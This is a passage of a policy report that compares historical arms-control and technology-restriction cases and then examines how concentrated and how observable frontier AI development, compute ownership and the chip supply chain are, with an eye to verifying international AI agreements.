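The cases of biological weapons, chemical weapons, interwar warships, ozone-depleting chemicals and genetic engineering vary more than the nuclear cases in how many actors could produce the technology and how visible the work was. They also vary in how much people would have lost by giving up the technology's permitted uses.

### A ban on germs without inspectors

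In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons, which use microbes or their toxins to cause disease. He was under pressure at the time over the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, and he let the army go on using tear gas. Britain, which had also given up biological weapons, proposed a treaty against them. The British draft banned research and provided for on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). The resulting Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons but has no inspectors.

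Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of their biological weapons programme a few months before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) describes how they set up Biopreparat in 1973 and 1974 to hide weapons work behind civilian biotechnology. Biopreparat had 52 sites, though some were only workshops or garages, and probably employed at least 50,000 people at its height. The defence ministry's own laboratories employed perhaps another 15,000. According to Leitenberg, the reserve factories could have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

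Western governments were not sure of any of this until October 1989, when the director of a Leningrad institute defected to Britain. An anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk had given them a clue in 1979. That same year, a senior British official called the biological threat "nebulous". Davis blames Western governments for closing intelligence desks and thinking only about nuclear weapons. The programme stayed hidden both because it was hard to see and because few people were looking for it.

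Davis says the Soviet Union did not believe the United States would be foolish enough to give up its biological weapons. One would expect such disbelief under a treaty that neither side could check. American agencies had encouraged the suspicion by using a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret American programme continued. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the false reports had not affected the Soviet decision to cheat.

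It is also unclear how useful the weapons were. Davis writes that the Soviet Union had long-range missiles ready to carry plague before 1985. Leitenberg found no evidence of such missiles and says the Soviet delivery systems could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska. If he is right, the Soviet Union broke the treaty for a weapon that added little to its nuclear forces, so a state may break a treaty even when the banned weapon has low military value. Better relations did not end the programme either. In 1990 and 1991, when Soviet missile bases were already open to American inspectors, American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow up to fifteen times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed.

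### Why the protocol talks of 2001 failed

From 1995, the treaty's members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories. Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, report that the talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, explained his government's reasons to the other delegations in a speech published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001).

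His main objection was technical. Thousands or tens of thousands of sites in the United States alone could do work relevant to the treaty, and their number and locations kept changing. American officials had concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce useful information. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, adds that a single room of equipment could make enough agent for a devastating attack. A government would not need a stockpile, because it could take over an ordinary factory and grow the agent from a starter culture within days.

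This argument is strongest for the smallest programmes. If a country has 10,000 relevant sites and inspectors visit 241 of them at random each year, they have about a 2 per cent chance of visiting any one secret laboratory, but a 70 per cent chance of visiting at least one site in a programme that has 50 sites. Even if they recognised weapons work on only one such visit in five, they would have a 21 per cent chance of exposing the larger programme within a year and a 91 per cent chance within ten years. Inspections might therefore have exposed a large programme like Biopreparat, even if they would probably have missed a single hidden laboratory. However, a government expecting inspections would probably use fewer sites, and Mahley objected that most visits would be to countries unlikely to cheat.

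The commercial objection was that visits could expose trade secrets. A drug factory's capacity reveals the size of its market, and its layout may reveal why it is more efficient than a competitor's. American companies had become warier of inspections after Russian officials visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana in 1994. The United States also had the largest declared research programme on defences against biological weapons, and did not want to reveal its gaps. American officials denied that lobbying by drug companies had decided the matter.

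Other governments had political aims that had little to do with detecting weapons. According to Ward, Russia wanted the protocol to define permitted quantities of dangerous microbes, which could have protected illegal work from challenge. Iran, China, India and Pakistan wanted to weaken export controls on biological equipment. Western governments disagreed about how ambitious the inspections should be. Ward argues that the talks would have failed even without the American decision. He had been deputy head of the American delegation, so he had a reason to spread the blame, but the Stockholm research institute SIPRI also saw few signs of compromise in early 2001. The United States then made a revival less likely. In December, on the last afternoon of a review conference, it proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the conference broke up without a result, according to the Acronym Institute.

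Political differences alone don't explain the outcome, because many of the same governments had quarrelled over chemical weapons and still produced a treaty with inspectors. Daley suggests that the technology made the politics harder. Inspections promised so little assurance that even modest risks to commercial and military secrets seemed unjustified. The same subjects are still in dispute. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that after talks in August 2026 the BWC's members had five negotiating days left to agree on recommendations for a 2027 conference, including on verification, and remained deeply divided over export controls.

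### How inspectors cover the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members and bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Many countries have chemical industries that could help make such weapons, and no inspectorate could watch them all closely.

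The treaty therefore sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, each with its own rules, as the OPCW sets out. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers dangerous chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 covers those it uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Companies report their work with these chemicals to their governments, which report to the OPCW. The rules are strictest for Schedule 1, and a fourth set covers other chemical plants that a government might convert to make weapons.

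Mahley explained why this approach suited chemistry better than biology. Only a limited number of plants can make the ingredients of chemical weapons economically, and they need recognisable equipment because the ingredients are poisonous and corrosive. If inspectors learn of such a plant that its government has not declared, that alone is grounds for suspicion. An undeclared fermenter is much weaker evidence, because breweries and vaccine makers also use fermenters.

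By 2013, 80 countries had declared 5,382 industrial sites. According to the OPCW, its inspectors carry out 241 industry inspections a year. At that rate they would visit the average site about once every 22 years, although they go more often to plants handling the most dangerous chemicals. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), inspectors can start one within 12 hours of notification, and the accused state cannot refuse. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

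Governments with chemical weapons had to declare the location and quantity of their stocks, with a detailed inventory and a plan for destroying them, according to the OPCW (2025). India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, the NACWC, reports that eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents and have destroyed all of it. The United States finished last, in July 2023. Fourteen countries also declared 97 former weapons factories and destroyed 74 of them, converting the other 23 to peaceful use.

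This is the most complete elimination of a declared class of weapons so far, and it involved many capable countries. But the largest owners no longer valued these weapons much. By the late 1980s, American and Soviet officials considered their stocks too old and dangerous for military use, and leaks threatened people living nearby. Both countries also had nuclear weapons. The treaty is therefore weak evidence about whether many countries could give up a weapon they badly wanted.

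Syria, which had no nuclear weapons, valued its chemical weapons more. It joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened to bomb it. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy, but it kept some back. International investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in further attacks, and in 2021 the other members suspended its voting rights. Chlorine is on none of the treaty's three lists of chemicals because cities need it to purify water, but using it as a weapon is illegal.

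After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, OPCW staff and the new Syrian authorities found chemical weapons that Assad had never declared. The OPCW disclosed the discovery in May 2026, as Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) reports. By September, Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). While Assad was in power, inspectors could confirm the destruction of the weapons Syria showed them, and the attacks left victims and chemical traces, but inspectors could not find the hidden stock.

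### Battleships and the ships that replaced them

Before the Second World War, only a few countries could build a modern battleship, and it took them years. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). In the long run, the United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions the five countries could not start building any for ten years.

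The treaty did not provide for inspections. Coe and Vaynman found that British, American and French officials all thought capital ships were too large to hide, because shipyards built them in the open and spies and newspapers would report them. The British Admiralty accepted that it might miss a small excess in tonnage but did not think this would matter. Germany later cheated in this way under a separate agreement with Britain, declaring the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons when it was nearly a fifth heavier.

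The limits reduced spending on capital ships for over a decade, but the navies moved to cruisers. The treaty capped these at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, and all five countries soon built them close to the maximum size. Cruisers were almost as easy to count as battleships, so visibility does not explain why their number was left unlimited. Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the United States preferred fewer, larger ones for the Pacific. A 1927 conference between only these two countries and Japan failed over this disagreement. The same three agreed on cruiser limits in London in 1930, but France and Italy did not accept them.

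Many Japanese officers resented being limited to 60 per cent of the American and British tonnage. The government had asked for 70 per cent in 1921, but American codebreakers were reading its instructions to its delegates and knew it would settle for less. In December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it would leave the treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of a further conference that had refused it equality. It then built two battleships of about 64,000 tons each, behind screens that kept American intelligence from learning their true size. While the treaty lasted, its members could see that the others were broadly complying, but this did not keep Japan in the treaty once it no longer wanted the bargain.

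Governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to the difficulty of telling military capacity from civilian capacity. A country with conscription could quickly call up trained men, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspections could have dealt with this, since the Allies had supervised German disarmament after 1919 and even the French admitted that it worked. But Britain refused permanent inspections because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material had fallen to what the Admiralty called "a dangerously low level", and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. American officials worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

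The powers could have avoided inspections by banning all motor vehicles, civilian and military, since a total ban is easy to monitor. Coe and Vaynman note in a footnote that this might have harmed the economy too much. Their explanation fits the difference between ships and aircraft well, but it is less complete for armies, because better monitoring would not have settled how many soldiers France and Germany should each have.

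### Chemicals that anyone can measure in the air

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments required rich countries to stop almost all production by 1996 and developing countries to do so by 2010. Every country has joined the protocol.

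CFC production was concentrated in a few chemical companies. The largest, DuPont, an American company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and only five companies made them in the United States. The Montreal Protocol could enter into force once 11 countries had ratified it, provided they accounted for two-thirds of world consumption.

CFC substitutes probably mattered more than the number of producers. DuPont opposed regulation for years but changed its position in 1986, when it expected to have replacements for most uses within a few years. The replacements cost more than CFCs, but an agreement would create a market for them, and the companies that made CFCs were best placed to supply it. American officials also calculated that preventing skin cancers would make the cuts worthwhile for the United States even if no other country joined, so the temptation to cheat was weak from the start.

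The Montreal Protocol used trade rules to discourage countries from staying out. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members, and later could not sell to them either. Each country that joined left the others with fewer trading partners, and so gave them more reason to join. In the simple repeated game, by contrast, each additional party makes an agreement harder to keep. From 1990 a fund also helped developing countries pay for switching to substitutes, and China and India joined soon afterwards.

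Air measurements revealed the treaty's most serious known violation. Since about 2010, governments had reported almost no production of CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make foam. Old foam and equipment still leaked it, but the leaks should have declined each year. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount in the air was falling only about half as fast as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, since 2012, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

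Finding the source took another year. Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where the wind often brings air from the Chinese mainland. They estimated that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The rest could have come from elsewhere, since few stations were close enough to measure other industrial regions. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning organisation, had talked to Chinese foam makers and found that 18 companies were using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternative.

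Chinese officials then inspected factories and promised tighter enforcement. Between 2018 and 2019, global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, to 52,000. Emissions from eastern China in 2019 were about 10,000 tonnes a year lower than in 2014–2017. Publicity probably contributed to these declines but may not fully explain them. Emissions of two related chemicals in the region had begun to fall one or two years earlier, so some illegal production may have stopped before the first report appeared.

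The scientists didn't need permission to enter a Chinese factory and learned no military secrets, so they avoided the trade-off between transparency and security. But their method was slow, giving a clear answer more than five years after emissions began to rise. The delay caused limited damage because ozone loss builds up gradually, but it would have been far too long for a weapon that a state can finish in two years.

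### A pause among biologists

In the early 1970s a few laboratories learned to join genes from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. This technique, called recombinant DNA, raised fears that a modified microbe could escape and cause disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other scientists published a letter asking biologists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and inserting genes from animal viruses.

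In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. Riskier experiments would require more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few would remain forbidden. The general pause had lasted about seven months. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

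The pause was easier to arrange because the field was small, and its leading researchers knew one another and depended on the same journals and funding agencies. Outsiders could not easily see a forbidden experiment, but a scientist would gain little from one without publishing it, which would reveal the violation. This protection was imperfect. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene with material that the NIH had not yet approved, and the public learned of it only months later, from a report in *Science*.

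The pause was short partly because its organisers had asked only for time to assess the risks. The research was also too valuable to abandon. By 1978 scientists had produced human insulin in bacteria, and weakened strains let them continue most of the work with less danger. A permanent ban would have been much harder to keep, since every laboratory would have had to give up these benefits while wondering whether the others were giving them up too.

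The pause also could not restrain scientists who did not need to publish. The Soviet government had begun setting up Biopreparat in 1973, partly to use genetic engineering to improve biological weapons.

### What the five cases have in common

The naval treaties support the claim best. Few countries could build capital ships, everyone could see them, and the limits on them lasted for over a decade. Governments could not agree on limits for less visible forces. The germ-weapons ban supports the part about visibility, because a very large violation went on for years without proof. The biologists' pause gives some support to the part about numbers, since a small community could agree within months.

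Chemical weapons and CFCs show that other conditions can matter more than the number of developers and their visibility. Dozens of countries could make chemical weapons, and nearly all gave them up, largely because the weapons had little military value for the leading powers. CFCs fit the claim, since they had few producers and could be measured in the air, but available substitutes and trade rules better explain why they were almost entirely phased out. Across the five cases, visibility predicts compliance better than the number of actors does, although Japan's departure from the naval treaties shows that visibility is not enough to keep a member in an agreement it no longer wants.

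| Case | Capable actors | Concentration of supply | Visibility of violations | Value of permitted uses | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Many states and laboratories | Low; ordinary equipment is enough | Low | Very high: medicine, food | Ban since 1972, no inspectors, large Soviet violation |
| Chemical weapons | Dozens of states | Moderate; key ingredients come from a limited number of plants | Moderate for production, high for use | High: chemical industry | All 72,304 declared tonnes destroyed; Syria kept some weapons |
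| Capital ships, 1922–1936 | Five main naval powers | High; few large dockyards | High for numbers, lower for exact size | Low; civilian ships are distinct | Limits held for over a decade, building moved to cruisers, Japan left |
| CFCs | A small number of companies in the 1980s; more could make them later | High at first | High for total emissions, but slow and hard to trace | High at first, then low as substitutes appeared | Near-total phase-out; illegal CFC-11 production fell after exposure |
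| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975 | A small research community, growing fast | High for funding, low for equipment | Low in the laboratory, high on publication | Very high: research, medicine | Pause of about seven months, then safety rules |

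## How many actors can build frontier AI

In October 2026, three American companies had the most capable public AI models, and one Dutch company made the most advanced machines for manufacturing the chips those models need. The number of actors depends on which stage of production is counted and how advanced an actor must be to count at that stage.

| Stage | Narrow count | Broader count |
|---|---|---|
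| Firms training frontier models | 3 near the top score in October 2026 | 11 large American and Chinese developers |
| States where those firms are based | 1, the United States | 2 with China |
| Owners of large computing clusters | 5 companies, with 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025 | Also smaller cloud companies, some developers and Chinese firms |
| Designers of AI chips | 1, Nvidia, with about two-thirds of AI compute | 5 main designers |
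| Companies manufacturing advanced AI chips | 1, TSMC of Taiwan | 2 with SMIC of China |
| Makers of the fast memory AI chips use | 3 | 4 with CXMT of China |
| Makers of lithography machines, which print circuits on chips | 1 for the most advanced kind, ASML | 3 with Nikon and Canon, which make older kinds |

### Developers and the states that host them

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability score. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*. If a frontier developer is one whose best model is within three points of the top score, the release reduced the number of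 frontier developers from three to one, although the other two firms were as able to train models as before.

Computing power is a steadier measure. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the five largest frontier developers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, all American or American-owned. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also refers to six leading Chinese AI firms, which brings the total to 11. Using a lower threshold, EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* counts more than 30 models by mid-2025 trained with about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, roughly the scale of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. If adapting someone else's model is enough, Luong's *Two Loops* (2026) found over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on a single website.

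Few states host the largest training runs. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models in Epoch AI's database. Smaller countries can still train useful models. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a public consortium in Switzerland trained one on public supercomputers and released everything.

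A company's headquarters and its operations may also be in different countries. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain but finds only one on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four are on Vietnamese territory. Which countries would need to sign an agreement therefore depends on whether it relies on governments to regulate their companies or the facilities on their territory.

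### Who owns the computing power

Many developers do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from such companies. A few owners could therefore enforce limits on the developers that rent from them, but they could also develop models themselves, as Amazon did again on 1 December 2026, when it released the weights of a large model called Ergo.

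Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five largest developers together probably used less than half. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 very large AI data centres were operating or under construction in July 2026, only three of them in China. Together they represented about 27 per cent of deployed compute, so anyone trying to find all the chips would have to look well beyond these sites.

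Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, gives the American share as 78 per cent for the first half of 2026. China's share is about 18 per cent by number of chips, but many of those chips are less powerful.

Each country's compute is divided among several firms, so these national totals can mislead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American compute advantage over China at nine to one but considers what would happen if China pooled its chips and the United States could not. On Epoch AI's estimates, a Chinese pool would be about as large as OpenAI's share at the end of 2025. Pooling would reduce the number of Chinese developers and could make the race closer.

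### One supply chain with several gates

Nvidia's share of the AI chip market depends on whether it is measured in chips, computing power or revenue. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that by late 2025 the five main designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) had shipped about 20 million AI chips. Nvidia accounted for roughly half of the chips but over 66 per cent of the computing power. The EA Crux Project puts Nvidia's share of revenue from data-centre graphics chips at 80 to 90 per cent.

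Most of these companies only design chips. TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, mainly in Taiwan, and joins each processor to its memory. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make most of that memory. TSMC and the memory makers rely on equipment from other companies, especially the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that only ASML makes.

Chip suppliers are better placed to form a cartel than nuclear exporters ever were, because any one nuclear exporter could undo the others' refusal to sell. ASML, TSMC and the memory makers do different jobs, and a chip designer needs all of them, so a refusal at one stage can stop production. Only the three memory makers can substitute for one another, so all three would have to refuse. The governments of the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States could together control the main stages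 of the supply chain, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 participants. TSMC's new factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany will give more governments some influence over manufacturing, but they will not add a competing manufacturer.

### China's own chips

Huawei already makes AI chips outside this chain. It developed a separate chain after American export controls restricted its access to TSMC, and it accounted for about 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025. It is much further behind in computing power, and Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 per cent as much as Nvidia in 2026. The main obstacle is memory. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one, SpaceX's Colossus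 2.

Smuggling makes up part of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100 equivalents" into China through 2025. One H100 equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it.

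Forecasts for the end of the decade differ. In *Escape Velocity*, the market analysis firm Futurum predicts that China will stop depending on foreign suppliers of AI processors in 2027 or 2028 and of advanced memory in 2028. But it also says that SMIC, which has no access to EUV machines, must print the finest circuits in several passes with older equipment. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030 but foresees other limits, including software. It describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them.

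That preference is the basis of an argument against export controls, which is that China has less reason to replace Nvidia's chips if it can buy them. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) suggests that tighter controls might lead China to commit fully to its own chip industry. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced plans to loosen the controls by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues that Huawei cannot catch up and that the controls should therefore stay.

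Export controls on chips have probably both kept China's share of compute small and pushed Huawei into building a chip supply chain that no foreign government can cut off. On current estimates, the first effect will be larger until at least 2028. Selling China better chips might weaken its motive to build its own, but it would also give Chinese developers the computing power that the controls are meant to deny them.

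If China succeeded in building its own chip supply chain, there would still be few suppliers, but an agreement on chips would need Beijing's cooperation as well as that of Washington and its partners. Large-scale exports of Chinese chips would change more, because buyers could then play the two sides against each other, as India did with reactors in the 1950s.

### How far behind the followers are

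Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag of open-weight models by finding when a public closed model had first reached the same score on a common scale. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the lag of the best open-weight model will grow by a day every day until someone releases a better one.

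Raschka's figures for lag at release have no clear trend. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026.

Other tests show longer lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, found a lag of 6 to 7 months on cybersecurity in October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were public. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a lag of 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, on purpose or by accident, so the longer figure may be more accurate.

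All of these comparisons use public models, and Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Suppose a leader finishes a model two months before releasing it, and a follower finishes one a month before releasing it. If the releases are three months apart, the follower is actually four months behind. If the leader never releases its best model, the public comparisons don't include that part of its lead.

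The lag also measures only how long followers take to reach a point that someone else has passed, so it does not show that they could have reached it first. TIME reports that some Chinese developers may owe part of their performance to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. A follower that depends on distillation would slow down if the leaders stopped. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists a crackdown on distillation among the reasons Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind.

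### Why yesterday's model gets cheaper

Matching an existing model becomes cheaper over time because computing power costs less and better algorithms need less of it. Epoch AI finds that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or grown 32 per cent a year. The EA Crux Project, citing Epoch AI's research on language models, reports that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain each year. Together, these trends cut the cost of a fixed capability by a factor of about 3.7 a year. The estimate for algorithms is uncertain, with a range of 5 to 14 months, so the combined factor could be anywhere from 2.4 to 7.

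As an illustration, suppose a training run costs $1 billion today and the cost of matching it falls by a factor of three each year, a slightly cautious rate. Suppose also that five organisations can afford it now and that this number triples each year as the cost falls. The last column assumes that frontier developers keep multiplying their training compute by 4.5 each year while chips improve at the usual rate. The EA Crux Project reports that training compute has grown four to five times a year since 2010.

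| Years from now | Cost of matching today's model | Organisations able to pay | Cost of a run at the new frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 5 | $1 billion |
| 1 | $333 million | 15 | $3.4 billion |
| 2 | $111 million | 45 | $12 billion |
| 3 | $37 million | 135 | $40 billion |

The third column is the least certain, because nobody knows how many organisations would be willing to spend $37 million on a model. If the number of willing organisations rose only with the square root of the fall in price, it would be 26 after three years instead of 135. At the slowest rate of progress in the range, the training run would still cost $73 million by then.

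The number of organisations that can build leading models may fall even as more become able to match today's. According to Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025 alone. At those rates, a single $40 billion training run would take more than two years of Alibaba's budget but only six months of Microsoft's.

Costs have already fallen at the lower end. If training uses 30 per cent of the full speed Epoch AI gives for an H100, about 2,200 of these chips could perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in three months. Renting them at $1.95 an hour each, the price Epoch AI estimates Anthropic paid in 2024, would cost about $9 million. This covers only the final run. A developer also has to pay for staff, data and earlier experiments, and chips and computing time make up only 54 to 62 per cent of leading AI companies'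 spending.

Followers are closer behind the leaders than falling compute requirements alone would explain. If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold a year, a country with a ninth of the leader's compute would need about two years to match the leader's current models, but the measured lags are a few months. Followers presumably also save compute by copying proven methods and by distillation. The leaders also use many of their chips to serve customers, so the gap in training compute may be smaller than ninefold.

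### Private firms and files that anyone can copy

Governments built the first nuclear weapons and owned the plants that made the material for them, whereas the leading AI developers are private firms that build AI to sell it. Brookings puts the 2026 spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion. A limit on bomb-making cost the nuclear power industry little, because reactors do not need weapon-grade uranium, but a limit on the most capable models would take away the product these firms are spending the money to make. It would also bind competing companies, and competition law may restrict what they can agree among themselves.

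Chips also age faster than fissile material. Uranium-235 from the 1950s still works in a bomb, but according to Epoch AI, the median time between a leading AI chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it has been 3.9 years. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total stock of computing power has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute is always less than a year old. If TSMC stopped making AI chips, existing ones would go on working, but anyone planning a much larger training run would soon be short of chips.

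Such a shortage would not stop people from copying a finished model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, performed about as well as Mythos, an Anthropic model from June 2026, on three simulated computer networks. AISI adds that users can remove a released model's safeguards and that nobody can recall the model. In Epoch AI's tests, another open-weight model, GLM 5.3, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each.

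Downloading a model gives a person a starting point for further training, but not the means to train its successor. Thousands of actors may therefore be able to use a capability while fewer than a dozen can create the next one. Governments could reduce the number of users by banning the release of model weights, but Mozilla reports that the US government debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

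### Whether the number will stay small

Those who expect the number of frontier developers to stay small can point to chip ownership. The share held by the five largest owners rose by eight percentage points in under two years, and the American share is growing too. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls access to chips the most important ingredient in developing AI and supports continuing to limit China's access. Anthropic gains from such a policy because it competes with Chinese developers, but data on ownership and manufacturing support the paper's premise.

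Those who expect advanced AI to spread point to what developers behind the frontier can already do. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, endorses a view he attributes to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, that governments can no longer keep powerful AI hacking tools out of malicious hands. In cybersecurity, open-weight models have tended to match a capability within about six months of a leading company publicly demonstrating it, which supports his view.

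Both claims can be right, because one is about who can advance the frontier and the other is about who can match what existing models can do. An agreement not to develop the next generation of models concerns the few developers who can advance the frontier. It would have to be in place before anyone trained such a model, since other developers would then be only months behind.

The number of actors able to build frontier AI would also grow while the agreement lasted. Suppose a training run banned by the agreement would cost $10 billion today. If chips and algorithms kept improving at a combined threefold a year, the same run would cost about $370 million after three years, and many more organisations could break the agreement. If only chips improved, it would still cost about $4.4 billion. How long the number of capable actors stays small therefore depends partly on whether the parties also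 restrain research on algorithms, which needs far fewer chips than a frontier training run and is much harder to see.

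## What outsiders can see of AI development

Outsiders can use commercial satellite images to watch a company build a large AI data centre, but hardly any of them can tell what its chips are doing on a given day.

| Activity | What outsiders can learn now | What needs cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Making advanced chips | Where the factories are, and when new ones go up | How many chips each factory makes and where they go |
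| Running large data centres | Location, rough size, often the owner and main user | The exact number and type of chips |
| Using power | Approximate capacity of a large site | What the electricity is for |
| Training or serving models | Very little | Records, sensors or inspectors inside the site |
| Small experiments | Almost nothing, unless someone talks or publishes | Access to staff, code and small groups of chips |
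| Ideas for better algorithms | Whatever researchers publish | Interviews and reviews of research, which may still miss them |

### Chip factories and data centres

Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). Satellites can show a new factory under construction, and Scher and Thiergart think a country would find it very difficult to build a whole chip supply chain in secret.

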